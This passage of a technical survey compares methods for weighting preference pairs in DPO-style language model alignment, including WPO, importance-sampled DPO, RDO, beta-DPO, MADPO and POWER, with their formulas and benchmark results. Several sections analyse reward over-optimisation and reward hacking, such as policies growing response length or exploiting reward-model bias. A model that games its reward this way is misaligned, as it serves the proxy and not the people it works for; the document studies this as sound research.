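AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length. On this benchmark, WPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 28.2% to 33.8%, averaged over five seeds. Without the correction for confidence, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%. The weights also helped with other loss functions, such as IPO, where the win rate rose from 25.0% to 29.4%. These figures all measure the quality of finished models, so they don't show whether quality holds up as the policy moves further from the reference.

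Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO uses the wrong weight. The proper correction divides by the probability that the policy that generated the data gave to each response, and WPO omits this division. Up to a constant, the two weights agree only if that policy was uniform, meaning it gave every possible response the same probability. For example, if two responses had probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 when the data were collected and still do, no correction is needed and both should count equally. WPO's raw weight favours the first by a factor of 1,000, even though it already appears 1,000 times as often in the data. Taking the geometric mean reduces this double counting but doesn't remove it.

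The objection is weaker when nobody knows the original probabilities. Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in such a case it may be reasonable to assume the responses came from a uniform distribution. In their own tests, WPO did better than DPO in three of the six settings, all on TL;DR, and worse in the other three, including both on AlpacaFarm, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO.

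There is also evidence that correcting the distribution is not the main reason WPO helps. A proper correction would treat the chosen and rejected responses alike, but when Zhou and colleagues weighted each pair by the probability of the rejected response only, they got about the same results as with both. Weighting by the probability of the chosen response only did worse than plain DPO in most settings. They interpret these results to mean that it matters most to reduce the probability of bad responses that the policy would actually give.

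One-sided weights depend on which response won, so they also shift the fitted reward gap. For two responses A and B, weighting by the rejected response adds $\log\frac{w(x,B)}{w(x,A)}$ to A's reward minus B's, which favors the response that is less likely under the current policy. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, the shift is −0.29. Weighting by the chosen response shifts the gap by the same amount in the other direction, favoring the likelier response. This may partly explain why the two versions performed so differently.

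WPO's weights do not make a weak KL penalty safe, at least in speech synthesis. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, and the word error rate rose from 4.8% to 25.6% with WPO and from 4.6% to 29.8% with DPO.

### Importance sampling in DPO

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put the full ratio into the DPO loss. Their weight has the same form as OCRM's, with the reference model in the denominator, and they recompute it throughout training. If the reference model wrote the pairs and can produce everything the policy can, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. Importance weights can also correct for a mismatch between training and deployment, which Lodkaew, Fang and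 colleagues (2025) address in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*.

They are less concerned with the accuracy of the labels than with the KL penalty, which DPO includes only implicitly. Let $\rho$ be the implicit margin divided by $\beta$, so that it is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Near the start of training, when $\rho$ is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

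$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The term in $\rho$ raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, while the term in $\rho^2$ is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model. When the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of $\rho^2$ is on average proportional to that of the KL divergence, so the term works as intended. When they come from the reference model, it restrains the policy only on those responses, and probability can move to others that are absent from the data. Importance weights restore this proportionality. Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions of the squared term's gradient and the true KL gradient in an example with four possible responses. The two stayed closely aligned with weights, but without them they diverged as $\beta$ fell and could point in opposing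 directions at low values.

To control the variance, the method clips the weight at a maximum $\epsilon$:

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right).$$

The best setting they found was $\log\epsilon = 1$, which caps the weight at about 2.7. Unlike OCRM's flattening, clipping leaves small weights small. A pair with a log-ratio of −20 has a clipped weight of about two billionths, so it contributes almost nothing to training. Flattening with an exponent of 0.001 would give the same pair a weight of 0.98.

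In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by training Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two passes through the data, using a gold reward model to label the data and judge the outputs. At the weakest penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, DPO reached its best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Adding a penalty on length, or an extra loss that imitates the chosen responses, did not prevent this. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level, and its divergence from the reference model settled at about 30 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted version moved further from the reference model than the other methods and had a higher win rate.

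The differences were smaller on ordinary benchmarks. On dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a GPT-4 judge preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers in 74.0% of cases, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted model scored 6.3% and DPO scored 5.8%, while χPO, a rival method that penalizes departures from the reference model more strongly, scored 6.9%.

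Much of the protection seems to work like early stopping. As the policy moved away from the data during training, the average ratio between its probability and the reference model's necessarily fell, and fewer pairs kept an appreciable weight. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an advantage because the policy stops learning from pairs that no longer resemble its own output, without anyone needing a validation set to decide when to stop. Someone who has a validation set could get part of the same benefit by stopping ordinary DPO when validation performance peaks. Neither method teaches the policy anything about the quality of new responses that have no counterpart in the data.

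## Weighting pairs by the reward gap: emphasise clear preferences or close ones?

Importance weights depend on how likely the policy is to write the two responses in a pair, not on how much better one is than the other. A pair that contrasts useful advice with a bare list of links can therefore get the same weight as a pair of equally good answers. Several methods use a reward model to distinguish such pairs. Some give more weight to pairs with a large reward gap (the absolute value of the reward margin), because their labels are more likely to be right, while others give more weight to pairs with a small gap, because the policy still has something to learn from them.

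### Equal weights as the starting point

The Bradley-Terry model gives no reason to emphasise either clear or close pairs. Fisher information, which measures how much one label reveals about a margin $m$, is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ under this model. This is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.045 at a margin of 3, so a label on a very close pair is over five times as informative as one on a clear pair, even though it is nearly random. The ordinary loss already accounts for this. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the reward model can represent their true preferences, then with enough data no other weighting gives more precise estimates.

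Weighting by the gap is therefore justified only if one of these conditions fails. Annotators may make careless mistakes unrelated to how close the responses are. Training may stop before the policy has learned the harder distinctions, or the reward model may rely on a spurious feature. A small gap may also mean either that the two responses are equally good or that they differ in a way the reward model has missed.

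### Reward Difference Optimization: more weight on clear pairs

In Reward Difference Optimization (RDO), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, multiply each pair's loss by a power of its reward margin $R$:

$$w = R^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives every pair the same weight, and setting it to 1 makes the weight proportional to the margin. With $\alpha = 0.5$, margins of 0.1, 1 and 4 get weights of 0.32, 1 and 2.

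The formula needs an extra rule for pairs on which the reward model prefers the rejected response. $R$ is then negative and has no real square root, and with $\alpha = 1$ the negative weight would train the policy towards the rejected response without limit. Suppose again that response A wins 73 of 100 comparisons and the reward model also prefers A. Using the absolute value of $R$ gives all 100 labels the same weight, so the fitted margin stays at about 1.0. Dropping the pairs with negative $R$ instead removes the 27 labels against A, and nothing then stops the fitted margin from growing.

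An ordinary reward model scores each response separately. RDO instead uses a "difference model" that takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs the margin directly. Two extra terms in its training loss push the output towards zero when the responses are identical and push it to change sign when they are swapped. After one pass through Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, the difference model correctly predicted 71.5% of test labels, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary reward model built on the same 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Without the two extra terms, it reached 70.8%.

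Wang and colleagues tested the weights, at first with ordinary reward models, on DPO and on RRHF. RRHF penalises the policy when it finds a worse response more probable than a better one, and also trains it to imitate preferred responses. Three language models then voted on 300 pairs of outputs for each comparison:

| Data and method | Weighted version wins | Unweighted version wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
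| HH, RRHF | 79.0% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| HH, DPO | 41.7% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| TL;DR, RRHF | 47.7% | 38.0% | 14.3% |
| TL;DR, DPO | 49.7% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Only the first result is clearly larger than chance would produce in a sample of 300. The lead for DPO on HH is 13 outputs. The RRHF run on HH also used different data from the others, with six responses to each prompt, four of them written by Alpaca, and all ranked by a reward model. Such a ranking forces an order on responses of nearly equal quality, which may explain why discounting close pairs helped so much there. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the difference model brought a smaller gain. Three human judges preferred the resulting RRHF outputs in 45% of cases and the earlier ones in 39%.

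### What happens when close pairs are removed

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) provides some of the evidence for favouring clear pairs. It describes an experiment that used ten reward models to estimate the strength of each preference. The weakest 20% of pairs made the reward model worse, and it learned almost nothing from the next 20%. Training on the strongest 10% alone did not produce the best reward model, because the model mostly learned surface patterns from those pairs.

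Strength here is the average signed margin across the ten models, so the bottom of the ranking holds pairs on which the models lean towards the rejected response, not just close pairs. Many of those labels are probably wrong. The harm from the bottom fifth is therefore evidence against trusting disputed labels, and the result for the next fifth is better evidence about close pairs.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the absolute gap instead, which they call the preference difference. They train a reward model on all the pairs, keep the pairs with the largest gaps and train a new reward model on them. Each pair therefore gets a weight of one or zero. Because the filter ignores the sign of the gap, it also keeps pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

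Lin and colleagues justify the filter with a calculation. If people prefer the chosen response with probability $p$, the ideal loss weights the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$, while the actual loss uses only the label in the dataset. The two losses differ by $(1-p)\,m$, where $m$ is the reward gap. They square this difference, average it over the data, and conclude that the error is smallest when $p$ is high and varies little. But their averaging step treats $p$ and $m$ as independent, although in their setup $p = \sigma(m)$. With that substitution, the squared error for a single pair is $(m\,\sigma(-m))^2$, which is zero when there is no gap, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then declines. The calculation therefore doesn't justify removing the closest pairs, and the case for the filter depends on the experiments.

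Those experiments used human labels from HH. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, giving these win rates:

| Training | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by gap filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| PPO, Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| PPO, Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
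| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The two subset columns show the best result among several subset sizes, which inflates both. Filtering by gap still beat a random subset by 6 to 11 points, so the choice of pairs helped. Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps instead produced reward models that ranked test pairs worse than chance. Lin and colleagues judge that keeping 50% to 60% of the pairs works best overall. They suspect that with stricter filtering, the reward model learns an oversimplified preference, much as it did from the strongest 10% of pairs in *Secrets of RLHF*.

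They also had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. Its twelve judgements were unanimous on more than half the pairs in the fifth with the largest reward gaps, but on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. In the largest-gap fifth, it agreed with the human label 83% of the time.

The reason the policies improved is less clear. The reward models trained on filtered data ranked test pairs about as accurately as those trained on random subsets, but with more confidence, meaning that their scores were further apart. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so unless the reinforcement learning code rescales rewards, part of the gain may come from optimising the reward more strongly.

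Preference strength can also be estimated directly from people. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares three such signals on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison: whether the annotator called the preference slight or clear, how far the annotators agreed, and how long each took to respond. Response time was a poor signal, possibly because annotators spent some of that time answering other questions about the pair. Unlike the reward gap, signals from people don't reflect the reward model's blind spots.

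### β-DPO: a looser penalty for close pairs

Experiments with the coefficient $\beta$ in DPO gave evidence for the opposite approach. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to fit the same labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), who introduced β-DPO, found that the best value depended on the data. In their figures, which *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on low-gap data from 43% to 33% but raised it on high-gap data from 7% to 31%.

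β-DPO therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\big[1 + s\,(\bar h - h_0)\big],$$

where $\bar h$ is the batch's average implicit margin before multiplication by $\beta$, $h_0$ is a threshold, and $s$ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $s = 0.5$ and $h_0 = 1$. A batch with an average of 3 gets a coefficient of 0.2, which restrains the policy more. A batch with an average of −2 gets −0.05, and a negative coefficient trains the policy to prefer the rejected responses. β-DPO also samples pairs from each batch with a preference for those whose implicit margin is near $h_0$, so it tends to skip both very easy pairs and badly misranked ones.

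### Margin Adaptive DPO: a weight for each pair

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that a single coefficient cannot suit a batch containing both close and clear pairs. Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) keeps $\beta$ fixed and weights each pair separately. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and uses it to calculate the explicit margin $h$ of each one. A coefficient then depends on the size of the gap:

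$$c(|h|) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}.$$

The coefficient is near $c_{\max}$, which is greater than 1, for small gaps, and near $c_{\min}$, which is less than 1, for large ones. It equals 1 when the gap is exactly $\tau$, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply it changes around that point. The weight on the pair's DPO loss is

$$w(h) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)} & \text{if } h > -\tau,\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } h \le -\tau.\end{cases}$$

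The second line is a cap for labels that strongly conflict with the reward model's scores. Rho lists no example weights, so the ones below are calculated from the formula, using a coefficient of 4 for small gaps and 0.5 for large ones, with $\tau$ between 3 and 8.

| Margin $h$ | Coefficient $c$ | Weight | Weight without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 4 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| +1 | 4 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
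| −1 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| +8 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| −8 | 0.5 | 1 | 54 |

The weights change most for pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response slightly above the chosen one, so the description "amplify close pairs, dampen clear ones" is misleading. At a margin of −1, a pair loses 93% of its weight, even though Bradley-Terry predicts that 27% of people would choose as this annotator did. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight eventually returns to 1, so the labels most likely to be wrong count in full. When the reward model scores the chosen response higher, the weight stays below 2 however large the coefficient is, and a clear pair barely loses any weight.

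### Whether the optimality result survives the cap

Rho's main theoretical result is that the best policy has an implicit margin of $c\,h$ in place of the $h$ that ordinary DPO would learn. This follows from the earlier formula for weights that depend on the label. If people prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(h)$, labels for A have weight $w(h)$ and labels for B have weight $w(-h)$. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t) = e^t$, the fitted margin is

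$$g = h + \log\frac{w(h)}{w(-h)} = h + \log\frac{\sigma(ch)/\sigma(h)}{\sigma(-ch)/\sigma(-h)} = h + ch - h = ch.$$

A close pair with a true margin of 1 and a coefficient of 4 therefore gets a target of 4. Its predicted win rate rises from 73% to 98%, mainly because the labels for B now have almost no weight.

This derivation uses the uncapped weight for both labels, and so does Rho's proof. The result therefore holds for gaps smaller than $\tau$. For larger gaps, the cap sets $w(-h)$ to 1, and the fitted margin becomes

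$$g = \log\sigma(ch) - \log\sigma(-h).$$

With $h = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, the capped target is 7.98, whereas the uncapped target would be 4. Even a coefficient of zero would lower the target only to 7.31, because the reduction cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A second proposition in the paper, that a smaller coefficient always lowers the target, still holds with the cap, but the effect on clear pairs is very small.

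The cap prevents unstable training by removing most of the dampening. Without it, halving a target margin of 8 requires counting each rare dissenting label 54 times. Rho tested the effect by reversing labels on clear pairs until the reversed labels made up 30% of the data. The gradient grew by orders of magnitude without the cap, while training with it was about as stable as ordinary DPO.

Rho also proves a bound on how much errors in the reward model can change the loss, but the bound's constant is too large to be useful here. The constant grows with $e^{4\alpha_0}$, where $\alpha_0$ is the largest absolute value of the reward. Several of the experiments use $\tau = 7$, and a gap can exceed 7 only if $\alpha_0$ is above 3.5, which makes $e^{4\alpha_0}$ more than a million.

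### MADPO's results on summaries

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for one pass over 97,712 TL;DR pairs with low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added parameters. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a model won only if Gemini preferred its summary both times. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO's net win rate was 31% to 35% against DPO, 65% to 68% against IPO, and 2% to 11% against β-DPO.

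Rho then separated the two halves of the method and compared each version with the original Qwen model:

| Training | Net win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0% to 44.9% |
| Dampening only | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| Amplification only | 80.0% to 83.0% |

Amplification accounts for nearly all the gain. The full method and the amplification-only version performed about equally at temperatures of 0.25 and above. When the model always chose the most likely next token, the full method led by 5.2 points, though sampling error on 1,000 posts could be as much as 3 points.

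Amplification mostly discounts disputed labels, so the ablation doesn't show that the policy benefits from learning subtle distinctions. The policy might have done as well if Rho had deleted the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the annotator. Another explanation is that $\beta$ was too high in the DPO runs. A coefficient of 4 gives a close pair the same target as a fourfold reduction in $\beta$. Rho tried values of $\beta$ down to 0.01 for every method, so at that setting a close pair in MADPO would have the target of a DPO run with $\beta = 0.0025$, a value Rho didn't try for DPO.

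The sensitivity tests fit this second explanation. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, raising $c_{\max}$ from 2 to 6 lifted the net win rate from 39.0% to 58.7% without levelling off. Stronger optimisation was still improving the summaries, which suggests that these policies had not yet begun to over-optimise.

### Evidence that the direction matters less than expected

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which does nearly the reverse of β-DPO and also improves on DPO. It subtracts a target $\gamma_i$ from the implicit margin $m_i$ in the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i)$. Raising the target makes the policy learn more from a pair, and γ-PO raises it for pairs with large implicit margins and lowers it for ambiguous ones. The table averages scores on two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

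| Base model | DPO | β-DPO | γ-PO applied to DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 44.2 |

rDPO, in the last column, is a useful control because it assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong and treats every pair alike. It still does about as well as the methods that use the gap, except on Gemma. Sun and colleagues also reversed 10% or 20% of the labels at random, this time with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and requires a fixed margin between the responses. γ-PO led β-DPO by 0.8 points at the lower rate and 0.3 at the higher one, whereas the lead should have grown if noise were the main reason to prefer clear pairs.

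*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how large the gap should be. It uses a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a stronger model rates them together with its own response, and DPO trains on pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set amount. GPT-4o rated responses to Llama 3.1 8B's prompts on a scale from 0 to 6. The win rates below are against GPT-4o and adjusted for length; the untrained model scored 31.7%.

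| Minimum rating difference | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected responses | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% | 2,542 |

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, while the win rates stayed within 2.4 points of each other. Each row is a single run, so the small peak at 3 may be chance. For someone paying for each pair, the result favours clear preferences, since 1,815 of them did as well as a far larger set. But it does not show that close pairs do harm, because including them lowered the win rate by at most a point or two. Larger sets also meant more training updates, up to a limit of 2,000 per round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap. These runs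 date from 2024, and Tsai and colleagues did not include a run without a minimum.

*ξ-DPO* aims for a cutoff that adapts to the dataset. It measures the gap from the policy's own probabilities, using the ratio margin $(a_w - a_l)/|a_w + a_l|$, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. This margin lies between −1 and 1. For example, averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give 0.2. Training raises the margin towards a threshold $\xi$, and pairs already above it have almost no further influence.

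Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ from the distribution of margins before training. They recommend the 95th percentile for low-gap datasets and the 99.9th for high-gap ones, where more of the clear pairs should stay active. On AlpacaEval 2, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile on low-gap data reduced the length-adjusted win rate from 57.5% to 56.4%, and lowering it to the 97th on high-gap data reduced the win rate from 33.2% to 32.4%. The evidence for using different percentiles is thin, because the highest percentile they tried worked best in both cases and they did not try the 99.9th on low-gap data.

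A separate experiment with SimPO gives better evidence that the dataset matters. Fan and colleagues found that reducing the required margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on low-gap data from 3.2% to 49.5%. On high-gap data, the same change made little difference, with the win rate going from 31.5% to 30.2%. Requiring a large margin between nearly equal responses can thus be very damaging, which is a risk for methods that amplify close pairs. Forcing clear pairs closer together is also risky. When Fan and colleagues changed *ξ-DPO* to pull margins above the threshold back down, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

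"Low gap" means different things across these papers. Fan and colleagues apply it to datasets built by a strong reward model, arguing that such a model can rank responses of similar quality. Sun and colleagues used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, so each pair already had the largest gap available by its scores. A pair can also have a large gap under the reward model, which is some evidence that the label is right, but a small gap under the policy, which is some evidence that the policy has not learned it.

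Emphasising clear pairs makes most sense when the labels are noisy, there are more pairs than training can use, and the reward gap does not come from the labels being judged. Human-labelled dialogue such as HH meets the first two conditions. Emphasising close pairs makes more sense when the labels are reliable and the policy already ranks the clear pairs correctly but has not been trained hard enough on the rest. MADPO's experiments support stronger training, but they used human labels of mixed quality and discounted the disputed ones, so they are weak evidence for emphasising close pairs in particular.

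### Over-optimisation and spurious features

None of these studies tracked true quality as the policy moved away from the reference model, which is how Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation. Most compared finished models, so a higher win rate could mean that true quality peaked higher, or only that training stopped nearer the peak.

A few of the measurements come closer to testing for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues scored RDO's outputs with both the reward model that supplied the weights and a second one that did not. With DPO on HH, the average score rose from 0.210 to 0.279 under the first model and from −1.010 to −0.961 under the second, so the gain was not confined to the proxy. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models for sycophancy and other unwanted tendencies. The filtered models generally showed less of them, although the results varied considerably with the amount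 of data.

In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, the average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. They note that reward hacking would produce this pattern, but that length alone does not establish it. In their test of minimum rating differences, larger minimums gave shorter responses, but those runs also had fewer pairs, so they may have had fewer updates.

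A more basic reason to doubt that weighting by the gap limits reward hacking is that any bias in the reward model also biases the weights. Suppose the model adds one point for better content and one point for greater length, and the annotators always choose the better content. The gap is 2 when the better response is also longer, but zero when it is shorter, because the two points cancel. RDO with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives these pairs weights of 1.41 and 0, and a filter on the gap likewise removes the second kind first, even though those are the pairs that could have taught the policy that length is not what people wanted.

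MADPO does not remove them at a margin of zero, but it can strengthen a bias in the reward model. In the earlier example of a reward model that uses only length, the longer response won 60 of 100 pairs and $\theta$ was 0.41. If that model supplies the weights and the coefficient is 4, those 60 pairs get a weight of 1.39 and the other 40 get a weight of 0.41. Refitting the same one-parameter model with these weights raises $\theta$ to 1.62 and the predicted win rate for the longer response from 60% to 84%. This happens because a weak but consistent bias produces many small gaps, and amplifying those gaps strengthens the bias.

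## Trusting labels less where the data are thin

A reward gap of 1 may be based on a thousand comparisons or on only one, and a method that weights pairs by the gap treats both alike. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, attribute part of reward hacking to sparse data, where a bad response can win by chance and a good one can lose. Their method, POWER-DL, combines POWER, a cautious training objective, with dynamic labels, which change during training.

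### How one comparison can mislead

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have a true reward of 0. Almost all of the $N$ comparisons in the data are between A and B, and on average one is between A and C. Because their rewards differ by 1, C beats A 27% of the time. The chance that the data contain exactly one comparison of A and C is at least 37%, so in about one dataset in ten, C has won its only comparison.

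In Rashidinejad and Tian's version of this example, the policy gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and writes it with a probability proportional to the exponential of the score. To keep the problem easy, they assume training has already found the right scores for A (1) and B (0). The only label involving C favours it, so DPO's loss keeps falling as C's score rises, and C's score also reaches 1. The policy then writes A and C 42% of the time each, whereas the best available policy writes A 58% of the time and C 21%. They call this Type I reward hacking.

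In the reverse case, Type II, training makes a good model worse. C is now the only good response, and the reference model already writes it 58% of the time. There is again a 27% chance that C loses its single comparison. If it does, DPO lowers C's score from 1 to 0, and the policy then writes C only a third of the time.

Both failures affect several methods besides DPO. For each of DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that some three-response problem causes a Type I loss of more than 0.15 in expected reward, with a probability of at least 10%, however large $N$ is. A similar result for Type II, with a loss of more than 0.1, also covers DPO+SFT, which adds a loss that imitates the chosen responses. (For χPO, and for IPO in the Type II case, the proofs require a penalty coefficient below a fixed limit.)

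The proofs assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. The second assumption matters a great deal because a single comparison in a dataset of 7,000 supplies about 1/7,000 of the gradient, so a run that stops early would barely change C's score.

Staying close to the reference model does not reliably prevent either failure. DPO's $\beta$ rescales the margin, but when a response has won its only comparison, the loss still falls as the margin grows. A bad policy can also be closer to the reference model than the best one. If the reference model in the Type I example writes all three responses equally often, DPO's bad policy is 0.08 nats away from it, while the best policy is 0.12 nats away. Any KL limit strict enough to exclude the bad policy would also exclude the best one.

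A strong penalty can help with Type II reward hacking. IPO targets a finite margin of $1/(2\tau)$, and the proof covers only $\tau$ up to 1. At $\tau = 5$, C's score would fall only from 1 to 0.9. But the same penalty would limit the margin equally for every other pair, including those supported by thousands of comparisons.

### POWER: caution about rarely compared responses

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the responses a given policy would write. When coverage is poor, reinforcement learning from fixed data often relies on pessimism, which means assuming a low reward for options with little data. POWER builds pessimism into a loss that looks much like DPO's.

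The derivation starts from an objective that has no reference model. In place of the KL penalty, it rewards weighted entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, with a weight $u(y)$ on each response:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \beta H_u(\pi), \qquad H_u(\pi) = -\sum_y u(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

These weights belong to single responses and are not pair weights. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda_x$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

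$$r(x,y) = \beta u(y)\log\pi(y\mid x) + \beta u(y) + \lambda_x.$$

The multiplier is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin, as $Z(x)$ did for DPO.

Pessimism enters through a contest between the policy and the reward function:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r(x,y)] + \beta H_u(\pi)\Big).$$

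Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and $\pi'$ is a baseline policy. The inner minimum picks a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but makes the policy's reward as low as possible relative to the baseline's. Lowering a response's reward makes the fit much worse if thousands of comparisons support that response, but only slightly worse if a single comparison does, so a policy gains little by relying on a response with so little support.

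Under some conditions on the set of reward functions, the maximum and minimum can trade places. The formula for $r$ then solves the inner problem, which leaves the Bradley-Terry loss plus a supervised term that raises the probability of the baseline's responses. Rashidinejad and Tian take the chosen responses in the dataset as the baseline and set $u(y) = 1/|y|$, the inverse of the response's length in tokens. (They mention preference scores and importance weights as alternatives.) The loss on a pair becomes

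$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POWER}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The last step is approximate because it drops the average of $u(y)$ under the policy as if it were constant. With $u(y) = 1/|y|$, this average depends on how long the policy's responses are. For responses of 200 tokens it is about 0.005, so dropping it probably has little effect.

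In the Type I example, the supervised term prevents the failure because C appears only once among the $N$ chosen responses, and raising the probability of the others lowers the probability of C. The coefficient $\eta$ only has to exceed about $4.7/(N-4.7)$, or 0.0007 for 7,000 pairs. In the Type II example, the same term lowers the probability of a good response because that response is rare, and POWER does as badly as DPO.

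The general guarantee compares POWER's policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$. If $J$ is the expected true reward, then with high probability, and up to constant factors,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[(C_\pi^2 + 1)(1+e^{R})^2\,\iota + \log(L|\mathcal{V}|)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions, $L$ is the maximum response length and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The coefficient $C_\pi$ measures coverage. It is small if any reward function that predicts the data well must also accurately estimate the difference in reward between $\pi$ and the baseline, and infinite if a reward function could fit the data perfectly and still get this difference wrong. The guarantee therefore compares POWER with the best policy that the data cover, and does not extend to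 policies that they don't cover.

The inverse-length weights keep the last term small. With 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, $\log(L|\mathcal{V}|)$ is about 19. With equal weights, the corresponding term is the policy's ordinary entropy, which can reach about 24,000.

The guarantee requires the true reward to be one of the reward functions under consideration, whereas off-policy corrected reward modelling is motivated by the opposite assumption. It also assumes the labels are noisy but unbiased reports of that reward. If annotators consistently prefer padded responses, padding counts as part of the true reward, and POWER does not protect against it.

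### Dynamic labels

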